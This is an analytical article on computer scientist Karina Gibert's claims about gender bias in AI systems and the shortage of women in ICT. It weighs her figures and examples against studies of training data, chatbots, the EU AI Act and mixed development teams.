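# Karina Gibert on gender bias in AI and women in data science

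## Karina Gibert's work and the figures behind her argument

Karina Gibert is a professor of artificial intelligence (AI) at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya (UPC), a technical university in Barcelona, and since 2023 the dean of Catalonia's professional college of computer engineers (COEINF). She also campaigns on two problems she regards as one: AI systems often work worse for women than for men, and few women build them. Her argument relies on a few headcounts, including the claim that women make up only 9% of Catalonia's professionals in information and communication technology (ICT).

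### Career and posts

Gibert has taught at UPC since 1990. She works on data mining, the search for usable patterns in large collections of records, and on decision support systems, which are programs that help a doctor or a social worker choose what to do. Her projects range from personalised diets based on a person's habits and gene expression to new kinds of social vulnerability after COVID-19, according to *Prof. Karina Gibert* (2023), a CV on the University of the Balearic Islands (UIB) website. Much of this work uses data about people, and anyone who works with such data has to ask who is missing from it, even before considering gender politics.

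She also co-founded UPC's AI research centre, IDEAI, which according to IDEAI-UPC brings together seven research groups and more than 50 permanent researchers. She is no longer its director. UPC's computing faculty announced her appointment in February 2021 and explained that the post rotates among the groups (FIB, *Karina Gibert, nova directora d'IDEAI*, 2021). In May 2025, the city council's *Interview with Karina Gibert, AI and data science specialist* (Ajuntament de Barcelona, 2025) still introduced her as director, while WiDS-Barcelona (2025), a women-in-data-science event that she co-organises, called her the former director. IDEAI's front page in November 2026 also indicates that she is no longer director.

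She became dean in spring 2023 and still held the post in May 2025. She helped write the Catalan government's AI strategy between 2018 and 2020 and sits on its data ethics committee. She has advised the Spanish Senate since 2021 and the Commonwealth since 2024, and before that she advised the European Commission on AI ethics. In 2023 she belonged to a working group on the gender perspective in Catalonia's science law. A gender perspective here means checking at every step how a decision or design affects women and men differently.

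According to her CV, Gibert began campaigning in 2017, when she had been teaching at UPC for 27 years and had just become the college's vice-dean for big data, data science and AI. On her university homepage, *Karina Gibert*, she counts five women's groups that she founded. In May 2018 she set up donesCOEINF, the women's commission of the college. On 8 March 2019, International Women's Day, she founded donesIAcat within the Catalan Association for Artificial Intelligence (ACIA). From 2020 until she became dean, she was the college's vice-dean for equality and ethics. In 2021 she co-founded a Spanish counterpart to donesCOEINF and became scientific director of Top Secret Rosies, an AI course for women finishing degrees in science, technology and the arts.

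### The argument as a loop

Gibert makes the recruitment half of her argument in *Building a Territorial Working Group to Reduce Gender Gap in the Field* (2022), written with Aida Valls, a computer scientist at the Universitat Rovira i Virgili in Tarragona. She makes the other half, on data and teams, in her 2025 interview. Together, the two sources describe a cycle in which family, culture and the media steer girls away from technology early, so few choose computing. Few women therefore reach the teams that design AI systems, and those teams tend not to notice when their data leave women out or misdescribe them. The resulting technology serves women worse. Women also remain scarce in the profession, so the next generation of girls finds few role models there.

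Gibert and Valls describe much the same cycle in reverse. A working group of women inspires and trains younger women, some of whom later join the group, become visible themselves, and inspire the next generation of girls.

Each link in the loop needs its own evidence, because one can hold without the others. A team of men could collect photographs of as many women as men, and a mixed team could buy a lopsided dataset and never check it. The 2025 interview shows why it helps to keep the links separate. Asked about the dangers of developing AI without a gender perspective, Gibert gave two examples, a bank's credit algorithm and videoconferencing software, and blamed both on the systems' training data. Her remedy, though, was mixed teams in every phase of design. She did not argue in that answer that women on the team would have caught the fault. The nearest she came was in the previous answer,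 where she said that in a society that builds its technology without women, their needs and rights are not considered as men's are.

### Training data, bias and gaps

Gibert uses the history of AI to explain why data matter. Early AI researchers tried to write down what experts know. Engineers would ask a doctor how to get from symptoms to a diagnosis, or a mechanic how to find a fault, and turn the answers into a program. This method ran into a crisis in the late 1980s, because people know a great deal that they cannot put into words. With machine learning, engineers stopped asking experts to explain their reasoning. They asked instead for records of real cases, such as symptoms with their diagnoses or breakdowns with their repairs, and had the program find the pattern.

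Those records are the *training data*, the examples from which an AI system learns. A bank's system might learn from twenty years of loan decisions. The new method has a limitation that is relevant to everything Gibert says about women. A program that learns from records has information only about the patients in them, while a doctor in an interview can also mention a kind of patient she rarely sees.

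A system shows *gender bias* when it works worse for women, or treats them less favourably, without good reason. Dictation software that makes more mistakes with women's voices is one example. A hospital program that schedules extra blood tests during pregnancy is not biased, because there is a medical reason for the different treatment.

In the sense Gibert's argument requires, data are *representative* when each group a system will serve appears often enough for the system to work well on that group. Data can mirror the world without meeting this requirement. A set of CVs that accurately reflected the 9% would contain nine women for every 91 men, so a hiring program would have far less data on women than on men to learn from.

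A gap like that can escape notice when engineers look only at the average score. Suppose (the case is invented) that a face recognition system identifies 98% of men correctly but only 80% of women, and that its engineers test it on photographs of which 90% show men. The overall score is 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 80, or 96.2%, even though the system fails one woman in five. With equal numbers of women and men in the test, the score would drop to 89%. The engineers could miss the problem without being prejudiced. Separate scores for women and men would expose it, whoever calculated them.

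Gibert and Valls use the term *gender gap* broadly, for both the shortage of women in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and unequal pay and promotion for the women who work in those fields. A firm where 5 of the 50 programmers are women has a gap in presence. If those five also earn less than men for the same work, the firm has a pay gap too, which a headcount would not show.

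### How many women work in the field

In the 2025 interview, Gibert said women make up 9% of Catalan ICT professionals "if we exclude traditionally feminised roles such as customer service, marketing or human resources". She did not name a survey or year, or say which other roles, if any, she excluded. Given her position, she probably had a real count in mind, but readers cannot check the figure without a source.

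Other counts are about twice as high. Gibert and Valls cite a 2018 European Commission report that found 313% more men than women in digital professions. Taken literally, that means 4.13 men for every woman, or a female share of 19.5%. If the Commission meant 3.13 men per woman, the share is 24%. They also cite 2019 US Census Bureau data, in which women held about 20% of computing jobs. In the same data, women's share varied widely across STEM, from around 10% in engineering to between 40% and 60% in mathematics, physics, and the life and social sciences. Computing was the only field where it was falling.

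| Group | Women | Date | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan ICT professionals, without "feminised" roles | 9% | 2025 | Ajuntament de Barcelona |
| Members of the Catalan AI association | 17.5% | 2022 | Gibert and Valls |
| Digital professions, European Commission report | 19.5% to 24%, depending on the reading | 2018 | Gibert and Valls |
| Computing jobs, United States | about 20% | 2019 | Gibert and Valls |

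The European and American figures are old, and neither is specific to Catalonia or Spain. But a few years' difference is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 9% and 20%. Part of it may come from differences in what counts as an ICT job.

Statisticians can count technology workers by employer, including everyone at a technology company, or by occupation, including everyone who does technical work, whether at a software firm, a hospital or a bank. The choice can greatly change the share of women. For example, if technology companies have 100 employees and 20 are women, the share is 20%. Excluding 22 people who work in customer service, marketing and human resources, 13 of them women, leaves 7 women among 78 people, or 9%.

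This reconciles the figures only if the 20% includes marketing staff, whom a count by occupation would already leave out. The American figure for computing jobs looks like such a count, and the European one, for "digital professions", may be too. If so, excluding marketing staff does not explain the gap between 20% and 9%. Either Catalonia has about half the usual share of women in technical work, or the 9% covers a narrower set of jobs than its label suggests.

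A narrow count suits Gibert's purpose, because she wants to know who designs the technology, and a personnel manager at a software firm does not choose the training data. Her criterion is weak, though, because excluding roles as "traditionally feminised" means excluding them because women hold them, which is bound to lower the share of women. It would be better to sort jobs by task and count those who design, build, test or maintain the systems. That rule might well keep some jobs in the count, such as labelling data or studying users, that directly affect whether a system works for women.

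None of these figures is specific to AI. For AI, there is the membership of ACIA, the association to which donesIAcat belongs, which was 17.5% women when Gibert and Valls wrote in 2022. ACIA had a little over 220 members, some of them institutions, so probably about forty at most were women. The difference between 17.5% and 9% does not show that AI is more open to women than the rest of computing, because ACIA is a scientific association that people choose to join, and it admits students as well as professionals. The loop argument depends on the share of women among the people whom companies and public bodies pay to build AI systems, which Gibert and Valls do not give.

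Gibert makes an economic argument about the shortage. In the interview she said that Catalonia had 15,000 unfilled technology jobs in 2023 and that the profession could use two, three or even ten times as many people. Gibert and Valls cite a 2018 forecast from the EU's vocational training agency that demand for ICT professionals would grow by 12.8% by 2030. They also say that 78% of job offers in Catalonia in 2021 were for ICT-related work. That is hard to believe of a whole labour market, and the figure may cover only the listings of the observatory that published it. None of these numbers reliably indicates demand in late 2026, but they make it hard to blame women's absence in the years they cover on a lack of openings. Gibert says she wonders every day why thousands of girls are not trying to join the profession.

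## Unrepresentative training data and gender bias in AI

Gibert gives three examples in her interviews: a photo app, video-call backgrounds and bank credit. She says each system works for men because engineers trained it on men. This mechanism is real and fairly simple, but the evidence that it caused these three failures is mixed.

### How a scarce group gets more errors

A program that learns from examples predicts an answer for each one, then adjusts its settings to reduce the total number of mistakes. Usually every example counts the same. Suppose 950 of 1,000 training photographs show men and 50 show women, and an adjustment fixes ten mistakes on men but causes eight new ones on women. The program keeps the adjustment because the total falls by two, even though the error rate drops by only about one percentage point for men and rises by 16 points for women.

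Having too few examples does harm even without such a trade-off. Fifty photographs of women cannot cover much of the variation in age, hair, skin colour and lighting, so the program will later have to process images of many women unlike any in its training data.

Engineers then test the program, usually on examples set aside from the same collection. Women are just as scarce there, so the average error rate doesn't show how often the program fails on them. Suppose 95% of the test photographs show men, and the program gets 2% of the men and 20% of the women wrong. The reported error is 2.9%, though with equal numbers of men and women it would be 11%. Halving the error rate for women lowers the reported figure only to 2.4%, while halving it for men lowers it to 1.95%. A team trying to reduce the average therefore gains more by improving the program for men, even though it already works better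 for them.

Even separate scores are unreliable if the test includes too few women. In a test of 1,000 photographs, that 20% would come from ten mistakes on 50 women, so the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%.

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, that guess a person's sex from a photograph, using a set of faces balanced by sex and skin colour. All three did worse on women, by between 8.1 and 20.6 percentage points, according to Badaloni and Rodà in *Why does AI seem to have a problem with women?* The test could not by itself show that the training data had caused the gap.

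### Google Photos

In *Calen referents quotidians de tecnòlogues*, an interview for the Catalan newspaper Ara (Pou, 2023), Gibert said that Google had trained its photo app on pictures of its own team, who were all young white men. She said that this caused early versions to label older Black women as gorillas.

Google released the app in May 2015. At the end of June, Jacky Alciné, a Brooklyn programmer of Haitian descent, found that it had grouped pictures of him and a Black woman friend under the heading "Gorillas", as CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans* reports. Alciné wrote that this happened only with photographs he had with her, according to a USA Today report in the AI Incident Database. The case therefore involved a man as well as a woman, and none of these accounts mentions age as a factor.

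The best evidence on the cause comes from The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023). Two former Google employees who had worked on the technology said that the company had put too few photographs of Black people in its training collection and had asked too few employees to try the feature before release. The article quotes neither of them as saying that Google used pictures of its own team. A program could not have learned what a gorilla looks like from such pictures, so at most they could have supplied the human faces in a much larger collection.

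The employees spoke anonymously, eight years after the event. In 2015, The Guardian's *Google says sorry for racist auto-tag in photo app* reported that Yonatan Zunger, a senior architect at Google, had pointed to other possible difficulties, including obscured faces and the need to process contrast differently for different skin tones and lighting. A shortage of Black faces in the training data is still the best-supported explanation.

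Gibert's version of the story may have started as a hypothetical. In her July 2015 Fortune column, *Google's sexist algorithms offer an important lesson in diversity*, Higginbotham (2015) mentioned the gorilla labels and in the next paragraph asked readers to imagine face recognition software trained on photographs of a firm's own employees, few of them Black. She did not say that Google had done this. Gibert's version closely resembles this example, though she could have got the story elsewhere.

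The incident supports her general point that systems make more errors on groups that are scarce in their training data, but it is evidence about race and only weak evidence about gender. It also shows that companies do not always respond to such errors by adding data. Google blocked the label, and when The New York Times tested the app in 2023, it could not find gorillas in photographs of gorillas. Google also tried to widen its data. In 2019, contractors collecting face scans for its Android phones reportedly targeted homeless people and students to get more dark-skinned faces.

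### Video-call backgrounds

Gibert told Pou that during the pandemic, a man who used a swimming pool as his virtual background on a video call looked fine, but when a woman or anyone with long hair did the same, their nose or whole face kept disappearing. In 2025 she blamed this on models trained mostly on photographs of young white men.

To replace a background, a program has to decide which parts of each frame belong to the person. Hou and Mullen (2020), in *Background Features in Google Meet, Powered by Web ML*, explain how Google did this on ordinary laptops. The program first shrinks the picture to 256 × 144 pixels or, on weaker machines, 160 × 96. Even at the larger size, each pixel in the outline covers a 5 × 5 block of a 1,280 × 720 frame, which is much wider than a loose strand of hair. The software can then smooth the outline along the edges in the full picture, but it skips this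 step on slow machines. Long hair would be hard to cut out at this resolution however many women the training data contained.

Google has published accuracy by gender for a similar program for phones. Pisarchyk, Hou and Raveendran (2021) compared the program's outline of each person with one drawn by hand. They divided the area the two outlines share by the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 100%. The average was 96.25% for women and 96.86% for men. 47.55% of the test photographs were of women, and the training photographs came from the same source, so women were probably not scarce in training either. Meta's *Creating better virtual backdrops for video calling, remote presence, and AR* (2022) reports similar accuracy for apparent men and women in a test of the company's own program on 1,100 videos. Neither result resembles the contrast Gibert describes, in which the software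 cuts out men perfectly and women hopelessly.

These scores can be high even when the software handles hair badly, though, because most of a person's area on screen is face and torso, which are easy, and hair is at the edge. Meta found that once the overall score passes 90%, it no longer reflects improvements at the edges, even though rough edges bother users most. Its engineers added a separate measure for edges, but their published comparison by gender uses the overall score. Averages can also hide rare but severe failures. If losing a face lowers a picture's score by ten points, then faces vanishing in 6% more of the women's pictures than the men's would account for Google's entire gap. Both companies were also testing their own products, and Gibert does not say which software she was using in 2020.

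Comparing long-haired men with short-haired men would help show whether hair is the main cause of the problem, as Gibert's mention of "anyone with long hair" suggests. If the long-haired men had worse results, adding photographs of women could fix only part of the problem. The developers would still be responsible, because they chose a coarse outline for speed, and that choice mostly harms women.

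### Bank credit and records of past discrimination

Gibert told the Ajuntament de Barcelona that banks' credit algorithms have systematically rejected women entrepreneurs because the algorithms were trained only on men's records, which do not reflect the particularities of women's businesses. She named no bank, country or study, so nobody can check her account. A bank's recent records more likely include few women than none, which could still produce the effect she describes. An algorithm trained mostly on men's records might treat a woman's career break as a warning sign because it was one among men.

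Bank files have a second problem, which adding more women's files would not fix. Suppose a bank's loan officers approved 600 of 1,000 men but only 30 of 100 women who were equally good risks. A program that learns to copy the officers will approve 60% of men and 30% of women. If the bank's engineers try to correct the under-representation by adding the files of 900 more women, whom the officers approved at the same 30% rate, the data will contain 300 approvals among 1,000 women. The dataset will then be balanced and accurate, but the added files reinforce the pattern the program learns, and it will still approve women at half the rate of equally qualified men.

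The engineers would do better to have the program predict who repaid instead of whom the officers approved. But a bank observes repayment only among the people it lent to, who in the original files are 600 men and 30 women, so past discrimination has made the data unrepresentative. To fill that gap, the bank would have to lend to some women its officers would have refused and see whether they repay.

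Amazon's hiring tool is the best-known real case of a program repeating past decisions. Badaloni and Rodà recount that it learned from previous hires and marked down women, as well as CVs containing the word "women". They also describe how Facebook showed an advertisement for careers in science and technology to more men than women because its system was keeping costs down, and advertisers pay more to reach women. Unrepresentative data was not the cause in that case, and balancing the training data would not have changed the price of reaching women.

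### What chatbots write about women and men

Chatbots learn from text that people have written, so their training data can leave women out and repeat old stereotypes about them. Carrillo Murcia, Vicente Ripoll and colleagues tested ChatGPT and the French system Mistral in Spanish for the Instituto de las Mujeres, Spain's public body for women's equality, in *Desarrollo de métodos de evaluación del sesgo de género en los chatbots*. The team had already published its work on these texts in November 2024, in *Detecting and Reducing Gender Bias in Spanish Texts* (Carrillo, Fernández and colleagues), so the results are for models at least two years old.

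Carrillo Murcia and colleagues asked Mistral and ChatGPT for 100 words about a person in each of ten situations, such as fighting fires, nursing or cleaning houses, and repeated each request ten times. Without instructions about gender bias, Mistral made about 10% of its firefighters women, and nearly all of its cleaners and nursery workers. When told to avoid gender bias, it came close to an even split in every situation. Given a similar instruction, ChatGPT made more than 80% of the firefighters and more than 90% of the civil engineers women, while every nurse was still a woman. In nine of the ten situations, ChatGPT was closer to an even split without the instruction. The researchers suspect that strong internal filters override what the user asks for, though they could not inspect them.

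They treat 50% as the ideal, which is debatable. If about one firefighter in ten is a woman, Mistral described the profession accurately. An even split makes more sense in a schoolbook meant to widen girls' ideas of what they could do than in a description of today's fire service.

Belotti, Fernández-Ardèvol and colleagues (2026) later reported in *The Uneven Politics of AI Bias* that many chatbots are now visibly cautious about gender but much less so about old age. This fits the suspicion about filters, because one would expect such a pattern if companies corrected the biases that critics complain about and left the underlying data largely unchanged.

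The Spanish team's medical test comes closest to Gibert's claim about missing women. The researchers had the chatbots play patients with a heart attack or with spondyloarthritis, an inflammatory disease of the spine and joints. Doctors often miss both in women, whose symptoms can differ from men's. Without extra instructions, none of the 40 simulated women described a set of symptoms typical of women. Reminding the chatbots that some diseases affect the sexes differently raised the count to 10 of 20 for Mistral, but only 1 of 20 for ChatGPT. Medical students who practised on these simulated patients would be poorly prepared to diagnose the two conditions in women.

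Carrillo Murcia and colleagues list arm pain as more common in women with spondyloarthritis, but it came up in only 3 of Mistral's 30 simulated women with the disease and in none of ChatGPT's. From this they infer that the training texts lacked good examples of women's symptoms. They may be right, but they did not see those texts, and the chatbots also tended to give every patient a long list of textbook symptoms. All the simulated women with heart attacks mentioned jaw pain or shortness of breath, which the researchers had marked as typical of women, but so did the men in the published examples.

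### Neutral technology and "blatant malpractice"

Gibert told the newspaper El Punt Avui in an interview that technology is neutral (Bruguera, 2021). She compared AI to a knife, which is useful in the kitchen and dangerous in a murderer's hand. She sounded much harsher in the English version of Ara's *Is feminist AI possible?* (2026), where she attributed biased AI to "blatant malpractice" and blamed the combination of biased data and the absence of women from the process.

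Both remarks hold people, not the technology, responsible for harm, but they disagree about when the harm happens. A murderer misuses a good knife, while a bank that runs a biased credit program as its makers intended is using something that was already faulty. The knife comparison works for machine learning as a technique, which can serve good or bad ends, but not for a finished product with a defect. Gibert put it better in her 2025 interview, where she said that the risks lie with the people who "create, manage and use" AI, which includes the makers as well as the users.

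"Malpractice" also implies that the engineers fell below a standard they should have known. That seems fair for a team that never checked how its program performed on women, but less clearly fair for developers of the largest models. Badaloni and Rodà point out that cleaning the vast amounts of data these models use is expensive and sometimes unfeasible, so companies often train on poor data and try to correct the model afterwards. They also think many developers know almost nothing about gender issues. Caroline König, an AI researcher at Gibert's university, told Ara that four years earlier developers had mainly aimed for the most accurate model possible and did not look at whether it discriminated, because nobody required them to.

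### Matching the data to the purpose, and the AI Act

Gibert told Pou that the make-up of the training data should depend on what the tool is for and where it will operate, rather than always including equal numbers from each group. A program that looks for prostate cancer needs no data from women, while one that screens for breast cancer needs data mostly from women. The same photographs can therefore be adequate for one product and not for another. Her rule addresses groups that are missing or scarce in the data, but not bank records that accurately reflect unfair decisions, unless "what the tool is for" also covers what the program is learning to predict.

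Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, contains much the same rule. It requires the data behind "high-risk" systems to be relevant and sufficiently representative for their intended purpose, with suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used. It goes further than Gibert's rule by also requiring developers to examine their data for biases likely to lead to discrimination and take steps against them, which could apply to the loan officers' old refusals.

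However, the article covers few of Gibert's examples. The Act counts recruitment and the scoring of individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, but not photo labels or video-call backgrounds. A woman who borrows through a company may also fall outside the high-risk category, since the Act refers to the credit of natural persons.

Under the original Act, Article 10 was to apply to credit scoring and hiring from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until December 2027 at the latest. Ara wrote in March 2026 that the rollout had been postponed and should finish in August 2027, the original date for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. If either later date applies to credit scoring, lenders do not yet have to comply with Article 10 as of December 2026.

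Gibert was referring to this delay when she told Ara that the rollout had stalled and that AI can still be legal without being entirely ethical. EU equality law already forbids lenders to discriminate by sex, whatever software they use, and Article 10 may close the remaining gap between what is legal and what is ethical in credit once it applies. The gap will remain for a video-call program that cuts off women's hair. The law can change practice where it applies. König's current project, a tool to help personalise the psychological treatment of psychosis, counts as high-risk, so her team has to make sure that it does not discriminate.

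The same article describes English insurers that stopped selling to divorced women on the grounds that they were financially vulnerable, and presents this as a benefit of regulated AI. The example comes from the newspaper, not Gibert, and fits poorly with her argument, since those women lost access to a service much as the entrepreneurs in her credit example did.

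## Mixed development teams, gender training and public awareness

Gibert's main remedy for unrepresentative data is to change who builds the systems. She told Pou that the problem "no longer happens" if women are represented on a team, because they notice that some groups are missing from the data. As an example, she told Ara in 2026 that white men with a built-in bias had trained AI so far, and that nobody had raised the alarm that, say, two million photos all showed men. Researchers have tested parts of her claim, and their results support a weaker version of it.

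### Noticing a gap and being heard

The claim holds only if a woman on the team notices who is missing, says so, and persuades her colleagues to fix it. Gibert's account of her own career gives reason to doubt the last step. She told Pou that she spent many years as the only woman on her teams, where nobody shared her way of seeing things. Colleagues often ignored her view because they heard it as dissent, when she meant it to complement theirs. She said that this position affects a woman's promotion, the value of her work and the recognition she gets. She told Bruguera that she realised one day that nobody had asked her in twenty years to sit on a panel examining a master's thesis.

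Gibert's ideal team therefore has roughly as many women as men and also varies in race, social class and age, because biases involve those traits too. A team in which half the members were white women might still have released the photo app that labelled Black people as gorillas.

How much a woman's experience helps a team find gaps in its data probably depends on the gap. If a set of photographs shows only men, a man who thinks to check can notice it as well as a woman can. Other gaps are harder to see. A bank's records might not show whether a career break was maternity leave, and counting the women in the records would not reveal that omission. Someone who has taken maternity leave is more likely to ask whether the records show it.

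### The experiment with 400 engineers

In the most direct test, *Biased Programmers?* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked about 400 machine learning engineers to each write a program that predicted people's maths performance from the biographical details on a job application. Around 80% of the engineers were attending a bootcamp at a large research university, and the rest were freelancers. Women made up 29% of the group. Each engineer then applied their program to 20,000 people who were not in the training data. The researchers had everyone's real test results, so they could measure each program's errors. They also had the programs assess candidates who differed only in gender.

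The researchers randomly divided the engineers into four groups. One group got training data with a realistic sampling problem, in which some kinds of people were more likely than others to be included. Another got data without that problem. The other two groups got the flawed data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and one of them also got a short, jargon-free paper on correcting for sampling problems.

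Flawed data caused most of the bias. Better data helped partly because engineers who had it put in more hours and responded more to rewards, which accounted for a third of the benefit. The researchers found no evidence that women wrote less biased programs than men. They also found no such evidence for engineers from minorities or for those who scored low on a test of unconscious associations between gender and careers. This is hard to reconcile with Gibert's remark about the built-in bias of white men, if she meant that women would have less of it.

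The published summary of the experiment gives no effect sizes, and with about 116 women spread over four groups, the researchers could have missed a modest difference. Each engineer also worked alone on data that the researchers supplied. Gibert wants women involved in every phase of design, including deciding what data to collect, and this experiment could not test that.

The study tested something close to raising the alarm by reminding engineers about bias. The reminder made their programs more accurate, but mainly by making the errors less scattered rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most of those who received it did not follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder. A woman who points out that women are missing from the data may therefore achieve little if nobody on the team knows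 how to correct for it.

The experiment's most favorable result for mixed teams came from combining different people's predictions. Two men's programs tended to make the same mistakes, while a man's and a woman's were equally accurate but made unrelated ones. If two programs both score a candidate ten points too high, so does their average, but if one is ten points too high and the other ten too low, the errors cancel. Averaging the predictions of two equally accurate programs halves the mean squared error if their errors are unrelated, but reduces it by only 20% if their errors have a correlation of, for example, 0.6.

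That argument is about accuracy, however. If both programs score women five points too low, their average will be five points too low as well. Real teams also usually debate the design and build one program rather than averaging two. The finding is easy to misread, and VentureBeat had to correct the headline and text of its report on the study. The corrected report describes the individual engineers as more or less equally biased and presents mixed teams as a way to avoid compounding the same error.

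### Studies of teams since 2025

Researchers have more recently studied people who work together. In *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) asked 27 pairs of software engineering students to set priorities for a bank's planned AI loan system. The pairs rated 24 proposed features, of which eight promoted fair treatment, eight risked unfairness and eight were neutral. One proposal was to flag applicants from low-income neighbourhoods for extra scrutiny.

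The researchers compared 13 pairs that included at least one LGBTQ student with 14 pairs that did not. The pairs with an LGBTQ student rejected more of the eight risky features (5.23 per pair against 4.29) but gave top priority to fewer of the eight fair ones (1.69 against 2.21). Counting both kinds of good decision, they scored 6.92 out of 16, against 6.50 for the other pairs. Magalhães and colleagues call this pattern meaningful, but the sample was too small for significance tests. They also didn't decide to compare pairs by sexual orientation until after the sessions, and did so because that split produced two groups of similar size. At most, the result suggests that mixed pairs are better at rejecting bad features than at prioritizing good ones. That would suit the role Gibert has in mind for women, but the result is not evidence about women.

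People in the industry believe that mixed teams help. In *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026) interviewed 25 professionals from four AI teams at a software company in Brazil and Portugal. The interviewees said diversity helped their teams identify bias, question discrimination and empathize with users. The researchers recorded these opinions but did not measure whether the teams' products were less biased.

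The case study *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026) lists a homogeneous team and failure to consider the variety of users as separate warning signs of bias. Separating them makes sense because either can occur without the other. The practitioners in the study also stressed that a team's diversity goes beyond demographics.

The study closest to Gibert's point about noticing bias is about race. According to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, Cheng Chen, Eunchae Jang and S. Shyam Sundar ran three experiments in which 769 laypeople saw examples of faces used to train a system that recognises emotions. In one version, the happy faces were mostly white and the sad ones mostly Black, and in another, every face was white. The researchers asked whether the system treated all racial groups equally, and most participants noticed no bias.

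In the third experiment, which had equal numbers of Black and white participants, the Black participants were more likely to notice the problem, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black. They seem to have reacted more to an unflattering picture of their group than to its absence, whereas Gibert expects women to notice when their group is missing. Engineers whose job is to inspect data might do better than laypeople. The experiment still gives Gibert some support, because belonging to the affected group made a difference, but it also shows how easily people overlook a missing group.

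None of these researchers compared women's work with men's, so the 2020 experiment remains the more relevant one for gender.

### Is ten technologists enough?

Gibert told the Ajuntament de Barcelona that if an organisation has fewer than ten technology specialists, its technology lacks a female perspective. She had just said that women make up 9% of Catalan ICT professionals, so her reasoning seems to be that roughly one specialist in ten is a woman.

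That is about right on average, since ten people hired at random would include 0.9 women, but a team of ten could still have none. Each hire has a 91% chance of being a man, so the chance that all ten are men is 0.91^10, or 39%. A team of ten therefore has a 61% chance of including at least one woman. For a team of five the chance is 38%, so some small organisations would still have a woman. An organisation would need 25 hires to raise the chance to 90%.

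By Gibert's account, one woman on a team is not enough. With women making up 9% of the profession, about 39% of randomly hired teams of ten would have exactly one woman, and only 23% would have two or more. Most teams with any women would therefore have only one, in the position Gibert describes. A second woman could make a difference. A Lab Manager report on gender-imbalanced teams mentions earlier research in which members of a minority took part more once people similar to them had joined. If women made up 20% of the profession, 62% of such teams would have at least two.

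Real hiring is not random. Women may prefer employers where other women already work, and a company that recruits through its employees' friends may keep hiring people like them. Both would concentrate women in fewer companies. In an extreme case, a fifth of equally large companies could have 45% women and the rest none. The overall share would still be 9%, but 80% of companies would have no women, whatever their size.

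The calculation also ignores what people do. A woman who maintains the office network has no say over the training data.

### Training, meetings and negotiations

Gibert does not expect increasing the number of women to end discrimination by itself. She told Pou that both men and women need training in gender issues. People, especially men, do things without realising that their actions affect women differently. The women affected often do not recognise the problem as one of gender, so they suffer from it without being able to act.

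Gibert says, for example, that organisations should include both women and men in negotiating delegations, and that whoever chairs a meeting should balance men's and women's speaking time. If nobody intervenes, she says, women ask less often to speak, people pay little attention when they do, and ten minutes later everyone applauds a man for saying the same thing. The chair has to know these habits to correct them.

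Balanced speaking time is hard to define. In a meeting of nine men and one woman, equal time for each sex would give her half the meeting, and equal time for each person a tenth. Crediting the person who first made a point is simpler, and it deals more directly with Gibert's complaint that colleagues don't take up women's ideas. Tatiana Caldas Löttiger, a lawyer who specialises in AI regulation, told Ara that women themselves must join the conversation and ask questions. Gibert puts more responsibility on the chair, which seems fairer to a woman whose colleagues already regard her as a dissident.

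A message about responsibility may change programmers' attitudes. Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024), in *'It wasn't me'*, randomly assigned 263 programmers in the United States to one of two accounts of technology. One presented people as controlling technology and responsible for it, and the other presented technology as developing beyond their influence. Programmers who got the first account expressed a stronger intention to correct bias in AI. The effect was concentrated among those who favour hierarchy between social groups, because the others were willing to correct bias either way.

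That is encouraging, because it suggests that training can reach the people least inclined to care. But the researchers measured only intentions, and they tested a short text about responsibility rather than a course on gender. The engineers who ignored Cowgill and colleagues' technical paper show that information does not always change what people build. Training would probably need to include practice in finding and correcting the faults.

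Gibert also thinks one-off activities are not enough. She told Bruguera that managers and executives have too little training in the gender perspective, and that well-meaning people tell her they have already done two gender activities that month. She wants them to consider gender in everything they do, including tasks where they would not expect it to matter, such as writing a job advert.

### Job adverts and the 60% figure

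Gibert told Bruguera in 2021 that research shows men apply for a job if they meet 60% of the criteria, while women apply only if they meet 80% to 90%. An employer that lists every desirable qualification, rather than just the essential ones, will therefore put off capable women without knowing it.

She named no study. Her figure closely resembles a popular claim that men apply for a job when they meet 60% of the requirements and women when they meet 100%. In *Anecdata, or how McKinsey's story became Sheryl Sandberg's fact*, Rice (2014) tried to find the claim's origin. In her book *Lean In*, Sandberg attributed it to an internal Hewlett-Packard report and cited an article in *The McKinsey Quarterly*, which gave no further source. Georges Desvaux, the article's first author, told Rice that the claim came from confidential interviews with senior executives and that he did not have the Hewlett-Packard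 document. Another popular book, *The Confidence Code*, cited a paper on Hewlett-Packard's supply chains, which Rice found irrelevant.

Mohr (2014) wrote in *Why Women Don't Apply for Jobs Unless They're 100% Qualified* that the claim had already appeared in dozens of articles. People usually quoted it to show that women need more confidence, which Mohr doubted. Gibert's figure of 80% to 90% may be a softened version of the 100%, or it may come from elsewhere.

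Nicks, Gesiarz and colleagues (2022), in *Gender differences in response to requirements in job adverts*, tested the claim on 10,468 people who were looking for work, had recently looked or expected to. Participants read an advert for an invented job that asked for five general skills, such as leadership and teamwork. They said how likely they were to apply, then went through a list of 70 kinds of experience to show how qualified they were. Men were willing to apply when they met 52.1% of the qualifications, and women when they met 55.7%. The gap was 3.6 percentage points, compared with 20 to 30 in Gibert's version, and it appeared only among the less qualified half of participants.

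The less qualified men rated themselves higher on meeting the requirements overall. But when the researchers asked about each requirement separately, women rated themselves slightly higher than men did. An employer might therefore get more women to apply by having candidates go through the list item by item. A weakness of the study is that nobody was applying for a real job, and the advertised job was not technical.

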